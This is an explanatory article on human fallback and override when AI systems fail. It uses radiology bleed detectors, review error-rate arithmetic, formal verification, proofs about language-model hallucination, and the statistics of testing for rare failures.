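# Human fallback and override when AI systems fail

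## What failure, fallback and override mean

Human fallback and human override both keep a person in reserve behind an automated system. Fallback keeps a task going, or brings it to a safe stop, when people can no longer rely on the system. Override means that a person rejects, changes or stops what the system has decided or is doing. Engineers used both in aircraft, nuclear plants and factories long before artificial intelligence (AI), and much of what researchers know about them comes from those settings. AI has widened their use because systems that learn from data encounter cases their designers did not anticipate, and because legislators, including the European Union's, now require human oversight for uses they class as high-risk.

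For example, a patient arrives at an emergency department after a fall and has a computed tomography (CT) scan of the head. Software searches the scan for bleeding inside the skull and moves suspicious scans to the top of the radiologist's worklist. This time it misses a thin film of blood, so the scan stays in the queue with the normal ones.

Whether that counts as a failure depends on the *specification*, which states what the system is supposed to do. Here it might be to flag every head scan that shows bleeding, and no others. The missed bleed violates this specification, and so would an alarm over the falx, a harmless fold of membrane between the two halves of the brain. *Failure* also covers behaviour that meets the specification but defeats its purpose. A bleed detector that doesn't flag a tumour has met its specification, but a department that let the software clear scans by itself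 would send the patient home with the tumour undiagnosed.

Such failures are common. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* (Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues, 2026) tested three bleed detectors on 3,902 head scans from a Stockholm emergency hospital, 176 of which showed bleeding. The best detector missed 17 bleeds and raised 39 false alarms, while the weakest missed 68 and raised 105. The on-call radiologist, typically still in training, missed 24 bleeds, and the specialist who reread every scan within a few days missed 8.

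A radiologist who opens the unflagged scan, sees the blood and writes it into the report has overridden the system. If the server that runs the software breaks down, the department's fallback is to go back to sorting scans by clinical urgency. A *handover* is the transfer of a running task from the machine to a person. It is much harder for a driver who has to take back the wheel at motorway speed than for a radiologist, because the scan does not change while the radiologist studies it.

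How closely the radiologist looks at an unflagged scan depends partly on trust. In *Trust in automation* (2004), John Lee and Katrina See treat trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, and trust does not always lead to it. For example, an operator may trust a controller but have no time to switch it on. Trust is *calibrated* when it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust leads people to rely on a machine for more than it can do, and distrust leads them to reject competent machines, as some paper-mill operators did with their automated controllers.

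Lee and See also ask how finely trust follows differences in capability, which they call resolution, and whether it attaches to a particular function or moment, which they call specificity. A radiologist whose trust was specific might rely on the detector for large bleeds but recheck the areas next to bone, where detectors tend to miss small ones. Strictly calibrated trust, meaning reliance that matches the system's reliability in the case at hand, requires all of this.

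### Stopping the machine and working without it

Override means that a person can reject an AI system's output, and fallback means that the work can continue without the system. An organisation can have one without the other. *The Best AI System Is Not the One That Never Fails*, a 2026 opinion column in the Mail & Guardian, draws this distinction and warns that "switching off AI may not restore human control". If staff no longer practise the task and procedures assume that automated analysis is always available, switching off the system removes a capability without replacing it. The column relies on an analogy with South Africa's electricity supply and offers no measurements, but the distinction holds without them.

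A hospital might let every radiologist delete the software's flags but staff its night shift on the assumption that the software will sort the queue. Its override is complete, but its fallback is weak because urgent scans would wait behind routine ones during an outage. Another hospital might rehearse outages every month, so its staff can work without the system. But they can't correct it while it runs if it sends "no bleed" results straight to the emergency doctor and no radiologist can contest them before the patient leaves.

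*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) places both arrangements inside a wider framework, which grew out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers. It defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which an organisation assigns people to monitor a system and to intervene. Under this definition, oversight succeeds when it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. It can pursue three aims, each more demanding than the one before.

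Handover is the least demanding aim: a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence, for instance when a scan never arrives at the AI server. Error detection is more demanding because the system keeps running and gives a wrong output, which the person has to recognise and decide whether to override. A missed bleed looks exactly like a normal result, whereas an outage is usually obvious. The most demanding aim is what Gaube and colleagues call synergy, in which people correct the wrong outputs and leave the right ones alone, to the point where person and machine together do better than either would alone. At that level, the errors that people introduce also count.

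An override can change a single output or limit how the system is used. In the framework's head-scan example, a radiologist changes one report, a governance committee restricts the software to certain patient groups, and a clinical lead suspends it altogether for some conditions. Gaube and colleagues tried out the framework by filling in its template for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. This usefully exposed unclear responsibilities, but they did not measure whether a hospital or employer that adopts the template has fewer accidents.

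### The argument for a person in reserve

The common argument for a human fallback runs as follows.

1. The system will sometimes fail.
2. When it does, a person will notice in time.
3. That person will judge the case better than the system did.
4. The person can act on that judgement effectively.

Therefore the system does less harm with a person behind it than it would alone.

Each premise needs a different kind of evidence. Mathematical proofs and the statistics of testing bear on premise 1 because they determine what anyone can guarantee about a system in advance. Experiments that time people as they take over a running task test premise 2. A natural way to test premise 3 is to give people machine advice that the researchers know to be right or wrong. Such experiments also measure automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. For premise 4, design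 documents and law show what controls and authority a person has, and accident reports show whether those controls worked under pressure. Records of deployed systems bear on all four premises, but a bad outcome seldom shows which premise failed.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) summarises a stricter list of conditions proposed by Sterz and colleagues. An overseer is effective if and only if she has causal power (the means to intervene), epistemic access (enough knowledge to recognise a risk and deal with it), self-control, and fitting intentions. Causal power matches premise 4, and epistemic access covers most of premises 2 and 3. The common argument doesn't mention self-control or intentions, so it takes for granted that the overseer is neither exhausted nor indifferent, which is a lot to assume. Faas and colleagues gave small groups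 of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds for each. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found the work ineffective and frustrating.

Premises 2 and 3 are also weaker if the person and the machine tend to fail on the same cases. Evidence on bleed detectors conflicts. In Moscow, Khoruzhaya, Sakharova and colleagues (2025), in *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, found no overlap. Radiologists reported all 45 bleeds that the software missed, and the software flagged all 12 that the radiologists missed. In *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage* (2026), residents missed 12 bleeds and the software flagged only 6 of them. Overlap is also hard to count. The Moscow experts could see both the radiologists' reports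 and the software's results when they decided the correct answers. In Stockholm, nobody re-examined the 3,517 scans that both radiologists and all three detectors had called normal, so a bleed that everyone missed would have been counted as a healthy scan.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not follow, because premises 2 to 4 concern only the cases in which the machine is wrong. The same person also sees the cases in which it is right, and will sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one.

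### When review removes more errors than it adds

Take a decision with two possible answers, bleed or no bleed. Overturning a wrong answer then always yields the right one, and overturning a right answer always yields the wrong one. Write *e* for the machine's error rate. The *catch rate*, *d*, is the share of the machine's errors that the person notices and corrects, and the *false override rate*, *f*, is the share of its correct outputs that the person replaces with wrong ones. After review, the errors that remain are those the person failed to catch plus those the person introduced:

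final error rate = *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Subtracting the original rate *e* leaves a change of (1 − *e*)*f* − *e*·*d*. Review therefore lowers the error rate only if

*e*·*d* > (1 − *e*)·*f*

Human review can raise the error rate even when the reviewer catches most of the machine's mistakes and rarely overturns its correct results. Suppose a detector errs on 1% of scans, and a radiologist corrects 60% of its errors but wrongly overturns 1% of its correct results. Out of 10,000 scans, the detector gets 100 wrong. The radiologist corrects 60 of those and leaves 40, but she also overturns 99 of the 9,900 correct results. The total is 139 errors, so her review raises the error rate from 1% to 1.39%.

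The condition is equivalent to *d*/*f* > (1 − *e*)/*e*. With a 1% error rate, the person must be more than 99 times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a right one. As the machine improves, the required ratio rises, and for a given *d*, the maximum acceptable rate of false overrides falls almost in proportion to the error rate.

| Machine error rate | With a 60% catch rate, review helps only if false overrides stay below | One correct output in |
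|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.7% | 15 |
| 1% | 0.61% | 165 |
| 0.1% | 0.06% | 1,665 |
| 0.01% | 0.006% | 16,665 |

The Stockholm detectors fall in the upper half of this range. Counting both misses and false alarms, the weakest erred on 4.4% of scans and the best on 1.4%, so with the same 60% catch rate the ceiling on false overrides would drop from 2.8% to 0.9%. Järlevi and colleagues did not measure what radiologists do with the detectors' output. Their combined figures, which they present as an upper bound, assume that a radiologist accepts every correct flag and dismisses every false alarm.

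The Moscow counts give rough values of *d* and *f* in practice. The software was wrong on 338 of 3,409 scans, or 9.9%. Agreement figures from Khoruzhaya and colleagues imply that the radiologists were right on all 338, and wrong on 16 of the 3,071 scans that the software had judged correctly. That makes *d* 100% and *f* about 0.5%, and the error rate fell to 0.47%. These figures probably overstate how well the review worked, given what the reference experts had seen. Radiologists were free to ignore the software, so *d* here reflects their own reading of the scan as much as any checking of the machine. The counts also don't establish synergy, because the study had no group of radiologists working without the software.

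People who can override a machine do not always do better than if they had followed it every time, even when the machine is much less reliable. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which the AI advice was right in 75% of trials. Participants overrode wrong advice in 9.7% of all trials and right advice in 20.8%. They therefore overrode 39% of the wrong advice (the catch rate) and 28% of the right advice (the false override rate). They relied on the advice appropriately in about 64% of trials, compared with the 75% they would have achieved by always following it. Changing how the advice was displayed did not help them tell good advice from bad. The false override rate fell from 32% to 23% between two of the display conditions, but the catch rate also fell, from 44% to 35%.

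Because of that pattern, telling reviewers to be more sceptical may well raise both *d* and *f*. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) separates over-reliance, accepting incorrect advice, from under-reliance, rejecting correct advice, and makes appropriate reliance depend on the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice. Knowing the system's overall accuracy is not enough. For example, a radiologist who knows that a detector is right 99% of the time might overturn one result in a hundred without knowing which ones are wrong. Her trust would match the detector's accuracy, but out of 10,000 scans she would, on average, correct 1 error and introduce 99, nearly doubling the error rate from 1% to 1.98%.

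Review also takes time. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) accounts for this in a rule for checking fields that software has read from documents. If an output is correct with probability *q*, an error causes a loss *L*, review costs *c*, and a reviewed output is still wrong with probability *r*, then review has the lower expected loss only when *q* < 1 − *r* − *c*/*L*. Since *q* is 1 − *e*, this means the machine's error rate *e* must exceed *r* + *c*/*L*. If review is free, this reduces to the break-even condition. In the 1% example, *r* is 1.39%, so even free review would increase the expected loss.

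The rule treats all errors as equally harmful, but in medicine some are worse than others. Järlevi and colleagues regard a missed bleed as worse than a false alarm, which a second scan can usually settle, although a false alarm may also lead doctors to withhold blood thinners from an older patient who needs them. In the 1% example, review would reduce total harm if the errors it removes did, on average, more than 1.65 times the harm of those it introduces (99 divided by 60). A department that reviews mainly to catch misses could reasonably accept more errors overall.

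The catch rate, *d*, can also fall as the workload grows. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) compares the available reviewer time with the number of outputs multiplied by the time needed to review each one properly. Once the work exceeds the available time, some outputs go unreviewed or all of them get less careful reviews, and *d* falls. The institution may not notice, because it sees only the errors that reviewers catch. For example, if 10,000 scans a month have a 1% error rate and reviewers catch 60% of the errors, they find 60 and miss 40. If the volume doubles and the catch rate drops to 30%, they still find 60 but miss 140.

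## What proofs say about systems free of error

The argument for keeping a person in reserve rests on the premise that the system will sometimes fail. That premise is false for a few machines, within exactly stated limits, because a mathematical proof can rule out every error of a given kind. The best examples come from board games and a small class of critical software. Other proofs, most of them published since 2024, supposedly show that language models, which generate text by predicting likely continuations, cannot avoid certain errors.

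### Solved games and verified software

Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved in *Checkers Is Solved* (2007) that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw. Checkers has roughly 5 × 10²⁰ positions, too many to examine individually. They worked backwards from finished games to find the outcome of all 39 trillion or so positions with ten or fewer pieces, then searched forwards from the opening until every line of play they needed reached one of those positions. A program that follows their solution cannot lose from the normal starting position. They did not determine the outcome of every middle-game position, so the guarantee does not hold if the game starts from a different position.

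Chess is too large to solve completely, but endgame tables give perfect results for positions with up to seven pieces, kings included. To build one, a program marks every checkmate, then every position from which a player can force a marked one, and repeats until it finds no new positions. The results are guaranteed only under the rules that the programmer encoded. Some older tables ignored the fifty-move rule, which lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, so they listed some positions as wins that would be draws in a tournament.

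In formal verification, engineers state in a logical language what a program should do, and proof-checking software confirms each step of an argument that the code does it. Gerwin Klein and colleagues used this method on seL4, an operating-system kernel, which is the innermost layer of software and controls what other programs can access. They proved in *seL4* (2009) that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C code always behave as an abstract specification allows, which means, among other things, that the kernel never crashes. They assumed that the compiler, about 600 lines of assembly code and the hardware worked correctly. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler for some processors by checking the compiled code against the C source.

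Xavier Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (2009) describes CompCert, a compiler, which is a program that translates source code into machine instructions. Leroy proved that CompCert's translation preserves the meaning of the source program. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested CompCert and other compilers with randomly generated programs. They found more than 325 bugs in various compilers, but six years of processor time revealed no wrong translation in CompCert's verified parts. The faults they found in CompCert were outside the proof, and one arose because its model of the processor omitted a limit on the size of a number.

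Proofs that a system is free of error rest on assumptions about the physical world that only observation can support. One such assumption is that memory chips hold their contents until a program changes them. On some chips, however, repeated access to one row flips bits in neighbouring rows, a fault known as Rowhammer. A verified kernel running on such a chip can misbehave even if its proof contains no mistake.

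### No complete specification for open-ended use

The rules of checkers fit on a page and settle every position. The head-scan detector has no comparably precise rules. It is supposed to flag every scan that shows bleeding, and specialists decide what counts as bleeding by looking at the image. To prove the detector correct, an engineer would need a formula that determines from the brightness of every point in the scan whether blood is present, and anyone who had that formula could use it in place of the detector. Engineers can prove narrower properties, for instance that the output for one particular scan stays the same as long as no point changes in brightness by more than 1%. But that property can hold even when the detector has missed a bleed in the scan.

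A specification for a chatbot would have to cover anything people type. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) point out in *Hallucination is Inevitable* that nobody yet has a formal definition of meaning in the real world. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, assume that each question has a set of acceptable answers but concede that people will never know all of these sets. Bowen Xu (2025) notes in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* that nobody fixes the tasks of a general-purpose system before building it. Without a specification, nobody can prove the system correct. Whether someone can prove in advance that it will go wrong is a separate question.

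### An answer key that defeats every model on a list

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli replace the real world with a formal one in which every question has exactly one correct answer. They call any departure from that answer a *hallucination*, a term that ordinarily means a plausible but false statement. They treat a language model as a computable function, meaning a program can work out its answer to any question in finite time. Its developers may train it on as many correct examples as they like.

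Their proof uses diagonalisation, a method that Georg Cantor devised in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others.

1. Take any set of models that a program can list one after another, and count each stage of a model's training as a separate entry.
2. List every possible question.
3. Define the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's answer, and so on down the diagonal.

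With three models and yes-or-no questions, the construction looks like this:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model 2 | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model 3 | no | no | **no** |
| Correct answer | no | no | yes |

Every model on the list is now wrong at least once. To get infinitely many errors, Xu and colleagues define the correct answer to each question as one that no model up to that number on the list gives. The correct answer to question 5, for example, differs from the answers of models 1 to 5, so model 5 is wrong on question 5 and all later ones. This works because free text always allows another answer, which yes-or-no questions would not. Since a single model can be treated as a list of one, they conclude that every computable model hallucinates under some computable answer key.

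This construction sets the correct answers after the models have given theirs. It therefore shows that every model is wrong under some possible answer key, which may not be the real one. Machines can still answer these questions correctly, because a program that runs model 7 and then changes that model's answer gets question 7 right. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) restates the argument and acknowledges its assumption that truth is defined outside the set of models.

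Xu and colleagues apply their result to real systems on the grounds that their formal world is part of the real one. This argument is somewhat persuasive for a system meant to answer any question. Someone could write a program that sends the model the question "Does this program print yes?" and then prints the opposite of the model's reply. A model that has to reply yes or no will be wrong about what the program prints, which is a real fact. But a radiology department has no reason to ask such a question, and the construction has no bearing on how often a detector misses blood.

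Bowen Xu raises three objections. He would not count every error as a hallucination, especially not one made in a world constructed to contradict the model. He notes that real inputs and outputs have a maximum length, so the possible cases are finite and a large enough training set could in theory contain them all. He also rejects the assumption that each question has one correct answer, because people can express the same meaning in many ways and because "I don't know" is not simply wrong.

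*Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) partly answers the last objection by allowing a question to have many correct answers. It counts every reply as correct except the model's most probable one. If that reply is "I don't know", then "I don't know" is the only wrong answer, so this definition of error is even further from the usual one.

Xu and colleagues also have results about particular tasks that support firmer predictions. One task is to list every string of *n* letters that uses only *a* and *b*. There are 2ⁿ such strings, more than a billion when *n* is 30. The list eventually outgrows the time available to any model whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. According to the paper, this includes all existing language models. For other tasks, such as deciding whether some of a set of integers add up to a given total, the prediction depends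 on the widely believed but unproven conjecture that P ≠ NP. A developer can act on results like these by sending the task to other software or having the model decline it, but handing the listing task to a person would not help, because a person could not list a billion strings either.

### Infinitely many errors can still be rare

Diagonalisation proofs concern how many questions a model gets wrong, but users care how often those questions come up. Suppose people ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that gets every question after the 20th wrong makes infinitely many errors, but users see an error only about once in a million questions. Suzuki and colleagues use an example of this kind to show that Xu and colleagues' theorem is compatible with an error rate arbitrarily close to zero.

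They also prove that a learning method can reach such a rate, whatever the correct answers are. Their proof uses rote memorisation. The method stores the questions and answers in its training data, repeats the stored answer when a stored question is asked again, and otherwise outputs nothing. Given enough examples, it will have stored almost every question that people are likely to ask.

The amount of data the proof requires grows exponentially with the length of the questions. For an alphabet of 27 symbols and questions of up to 20 characters, it exceeds 10³⁰ examples. This growth also weakens Bowen Xu's point that the possible cases are finite. Suzuki and colleagues show that no method can do much better in the worst case unless it exploits some regularity in language, which their proof deliberately does not assume. They want to show that when hallucinations cause trouble in practice, the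 cause is the data or the algorithm and not the diagonal argument. They do not claim that real models need so many examples.

This theorem succeeds as a reply to Xu and colleagues, but it gives a hospital no assurance about a product. It requires every training answer to be acceptable and the questions in use to follow the same distribution as those in training. Developers also cannot work out in advance how much data is enough unless they know something about how long the questions will be.

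Bowen Xu disputes the second requirement in his own argument that errors are inevitable. In what he calls an open world, the future need not resemble the past, and no finite experience guarantees a correct generalisation. He argues that developers can correct false memorisation, where a model contradicts its training data, but cannot eliminate false generalisation to new cases. For example, a bleed detector trained on images from one make of scanner may misread images from another make that the hospital buys later. The argument shows that past success cannot guarantee future success, but it does not show that errors are inevitable, because an error that nobody can rule out may still never happen. Xu also gives no estimate of how often such errors occur.

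### Facts that appear once in the training data

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a lower limit on the error rate of base models, which have learned to imitate a large body of text but have not yet had the further training that turns them into assistants. The paper argues that imitating the text produces some errors even if the text contains none.

The proof compares generating statements with judging them. Divide all plausible statements into valid ones, *V*, and errors, *E*, and write |*V*| and |*E*| for how many there are of each. Then set a test in which half the items come from the training text and half are errors picked at random. A language model can take this test if it accepts every statement to which it gives a probability above 1/|*E*| and rejects the rest. Kalai and colleagues show that

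generation error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate on the test) − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

The last term, *δ*, measures miscalibration, which is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and the share of training text those statements make up.

The model can misjudge a test item in two ways. It may accept an error, which means it also generates that error with a probability above 1/|*E*|. Or it may reject valid statements that make up, say, a tenth of the training text. If the model is calibrated, it then puts at least a tenth of its probability on statements with probabilities below 1/|*E*|. When valid statements are few compared with errors, they can account for little of that tenth at less than 1/|*E*| each, so nearly all of it falls on errors. Birthdays have 364 wrong dates for every right one, so a calibrated model that misjudges 10% of the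 test items must generate errors at least 19.7% of the time (20% minus 1/364).

Birthdays have no pattern to learn, so a model can only know those it has seen. Kalai and colleagues estimate how much it has not seen from the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. Alan Turing devised this kind of estimate, and the idea is that if a fifth of the examples so far concern people mentioned only once, then about a fifth of future examples will concern people not mentioned at all. The paper summarises the consequence as a hallucination rate of at least 20% on birthdays. The theorem itself subtracts corrections, one of which shrinks as the number of examples, *N*, grows. With a probability of at least 99%,

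error rate ≥ (share seen once) − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

For a calibrated model and a once-seen share of 20%, this works out as follows.

| Training examples | Correction for sample size (percentage points) | Error rate at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 11.8 | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 1.5 | 18.0% |
| 10 billion | 0.2 | 19.3% |

This lower limit on the error rate is nearly as high as it could be, because a companion result describes a calibrated algorithm with an error rate of at most about 20.1% at 100 million examples. The limit also explains why models rarely get the birthday of someone like Einstein wrong, since that birthday appears many times in the training text.

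A system can avoid this limit by giving up calibration. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, describe a program that answers using a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, so they regard hallucination as inevitable only for base models. Xu and colleagues could still construct a hypothetical world in which 3 + 8 is not 11 and the calculator is wrong, but that is not the world in which people would use the program. They also accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* states that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain, but that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some real questions have no answer that anyone could find.

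Bowen Xu replies that people do not want a machine that only repeats what it has stored. A system that has learned that 1 + 1 = 2 and that doubling a number means adding it to itself should be able to work out 1 × 2. A program such as a calculator can answer new questions without error when someone has supplied a correct general rule, but nobody has such a rule for most of what people ask a chatbot.

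Existing models also often answer when they should abstain. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) gave 4,326 factual questions to four models released in 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. In one condition, the instructions amounted to one point for a correct answer, none for abstaining and minus three for an error. All four models scored below the zero they would have got by always abstaining, which means that fewer than three-quarters of the answers each gave were right.

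### Trade-offs inside a single answer

Where Kalai and colleagues ask what a model can learn, Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, asks what happens when it combines the things it has learned. He pictures the parts of a model as bidders in an auction, each holding some knowledge and competing to influence the answer. An ideal answer would have four properties:

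- it reports the parts' knowledge truthfully;
- it shows no more confidence than they supplied;
- it draws on every relevant part;
- it is the best answer that the available knowledge allows.

His theorem states that no method of combining the parts can secure all four when they compete over a fact that they all hold.

Karpowicz gives the example of a model asked about the outcome of trade talks when its only information is that the talks took place and that one country wanted an agreement. The reply "I don't know" is truthful but leaves out useful information. "They agreed to cut tariffs by 15%" is complete but invented. A reply that the talks concerned trade but that the outcome is unknown is truthful and uses the available information, though a user may find it unsatisfying. Many people would consider this last reply the right one, but Karpowicz counts it as a sacrifice because his standard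 for the best answer includes how well it satisfies the user.

He proves versions of the result for an idealised auction, a set of probability forecasts, and the transformer, the architecture behind most language models. In the forecast version, suppose one part assigns a probability of 0.9 to the word that turns out to be correct and another assigns it 0.1, so their average is 0.5. A common penalty for forecasts is −log₂ of the probability given to what happened. This penalty is 0.15 for the first part and 3.32 for the second, or 1.74 on average, but only 1 for the combined forecast. The combination therefore appears more confident than its parts justify, by 0.74. If both parts had assigned it 0.5, the gap would be zero.

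Calling such a gap hallucination is questionable. The same inequality explains why averaging forecasts usually helps, since under this penalty the average forecast never does worse than the individual forecasts do on average. In the transformer version, the gap also changes when an analyst divides the model into parts differently, even though the output stays the same. Karpowicz acknowledges this and treats the gap as a matter of accounting. He also says he has not proved that every model or query must fail, or that an overconfident answer must be false, and he leaves empirical tests to later work. The theorem describes a tension that designers may have to manage, but it gives no error rate.

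His distinction between support and truth is more useful for anyone who checks a model's output. An answer is supported if it stays within what a fixed body of evidence implies, and under certain conditions a program can determine this mechanically. An answer can be supported but false if the evidence is wrong, or true without being supported.

### The same limits for human reviewers

Xu and colleagues conclude that language models should not make safety-critical decisions without external aids such as knowledge bases and human control. That advice may be sound, but their theorem does not show that a person would do better. If a radiologist's judgement is a computable function of the scan and what she has learned, the diagonal construction also yields an answer key under which she is wrong. The same is true of the radiologist and the detector together, since their final report is then a computable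 function of the scan. Xu and colleagues use the same reasoning when they treat a group of models as one model.

John Lucas and Roger Penrose argued from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that human reasoning is not computable, though most logicians reject the argument. Even if they were right, the diagonal proof would only fail to apply to people, which would not be evidence that a radiologist reads scans correctly. Bowen Xu argues that a second model trained to detect the first model's errors has to generalise to new cases and will sometimes fail. Human reviewers also have to generalise, so this limit on learning applies to them too.

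A reviewer can still have an advantage if she has information the system lacks. Xu and colleagues say their theorem does not cover a model that receives facts about the correct answer from outside its training examples, such as from a database. A doctor who doubts a "no bleed" result can examine the patient, look up an earlier scan or order a new one. People can also supply such information during development. Karpowicz cites a proof by Karbasi and colleagues that an automatic detector of hallucinations cannot succeed if it learns only from correct statements, but can succeed if experts also give it examples labelled as false.

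## How much testing can show about rare failures

When developers cannot prove that a system is correct, they run it and count the failures. A long run without failures is good evidence that failures are rare, but it cannot show that they never happen. However long the run, a system that fails rarely enough would probably produce the same record. For example, a detector that misses one bleed in 10,000 has about a 90% chance of finding the bleed in every one of 1,000 scans.

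What testing can do is rule out higher failure rates. If a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, a clean record counts against a failure rate of *p* when this chance is 5% or less:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). The top of the fraction is almost exactly −3, and for small *p* the bottom is very close to −*p*, so

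*n* ≥ 3/*p* (approximately)

A hospital must test a detector on about 3,000 bleeds without a miss to claim with 95% confidence that the detector misses fewer than one in 1,000. At the Stockholm hospital's rate of bleeds, that would take about 66,500 scans. A single miss raises the requirement to about 4,740 bleeds.

The 95% confidence level means that a system with a failure rate above *p* would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the test. The probability that the rate is below *p* need not be 95%, because it also depends on how plausible such a low rate was before the test.

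### One failure in a billion hours

Civil aviation limits failures that could destroy an aircraft to one per billion flight hours. If each hour is a trial, the 3/*p* rule requires about 3 billion hours without a failure to show that a system meets this limit. That would take 342,000 years with one copy of the system, or 342 years with a thousand copies running in parallel.

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini considered four ways to show that a system very rarely fails: testing the finished system, extrapolating from the falling failure rate as engineers remove faults, calculating reliability from the system's parts, and arguing from good engineering practice. Combining these kinds of evidence lets an assessor claim higher reliability, but they concluded that the gain is too small for systems that rely on complex software.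 In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they recalled that requirements of fewer than one failure in a billion hours had prompted the earlier paper.

Also in 1993, Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* and extended it to systems with a built-in backup. Suppose two teams write separate programs for the same job, and each program fails once in 100,000 hours, a rate that a fleet can test. If the failures are independent, both programs fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours, a tenth of the rate the aviation limit allows. But if one in a thousand of a program's failures also affects the other, they fail together once in 100 million hours, ten times more often than the limit allows. Ruling out such a small overlap would take as much testing as the backup was meant to save.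 The same objection applies to a person who backs up a machine.

The rate of road deaths is a much easier target to test against. In 2013 the United States had 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven, which at 25 miles an hour is one in 3.7 million hours. Under the 3/*p* rule, driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers, a figure that Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, published in 2016. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would cover that distance in twelve and a half years. If the cars do have fatal crashes, showing that they are 20% safer than human drivers would take about 5 billion miles.

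### Evidence from before the test

The 3/*p* rule does not use anything engineers knew about the system before they tested it. Bayesian inference includes that knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results. But nobody can justify a complete distribution, and when a test produces few or no failures, the arbitrary parts of the prior may determine the result.

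Conservative Bayesian inference asks the assessor only for what she can defend. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply it to driverless cars. Their assessor states a confidence, *θ*, that the car already meets an engineering goal, *ε*, of one-hundredth of the human death rate. Of all the priors that fit this statement, the method then uses the one that leads to the lowest final confidence. If no deaths occur in *n* miles, that prior puts a probability of *θ* exactly on *ε* and the rest just above *p*, the human rate. By Bayes' theorem, the confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human driver is

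*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

Setting this to 95% and solving for *n* gives approximately

*n* = ln[19(1 − *θ*)/*θ*] / (*p* − *ε*)

| Confidence before the test that the car meets the goal | Miles without a death needed for 95% confidence that it matches human drivers |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

An assessor who starts with 90% confidence needs a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's mileage, and one who starts with 95% needs no road test. The reduced testing is therefore only as trustworthy as the evidence for *θ*. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this evidence could come from a simple safety subsystem, such as one that stops the car without using any learned component, because engineers can verify such software by conventional means. The track record of similar verified systems would show how much confidence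 that verification justifies. Simulation can provide further evidence.

The method also cannot support a claim that the car is safer than *ε*, no matter how many clean miles the car drives. Once people have died, the method requires a very large number of miles. Zhao and colleagues calculate that a car with 43 deaths on its record would need 79 billion miles to support the claim of being 20% safer, even with a *θ* of 90%.

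### When a clean record lowers confidence

All these calculations assume that the trials are independent, but failures often come in bursts. A car that drives into unusual weather may make one mistake after another, and a program may keep failing because its first error corrupted its memory. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, find that if an assessor has some doubt about independence, a long run without failures can reduce the assessor's confidence.

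A simplified version of their argument uses three candidate systems. The assessor wants to claim that the system she is testing fails less than once in 10,000 trials. Before the test, she gives:

- 75% to a good system that fails once in 100,000 trials;
- 24% to a bad system that fails once in 10,000;
- 1% to an all-or-nothing system, which has one chance in 10,000 of failing every trial and otherwise passes every trial.

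| Trials without a failure | Confidence that the system is good |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 10,000 | 87% |
| 50,000 | 98% |
| 500,000 | 34% |
| 1 million | 0.3% |

At first, the clean record makes the bad system less likely, and confidence rises. But a good system should fail about ten times in a million trials and has only a 1 in 22,000 chance of never failing. The all-or-nothing system almost always produces a clean record, so after a million trials without a failure, it is the better explanation.

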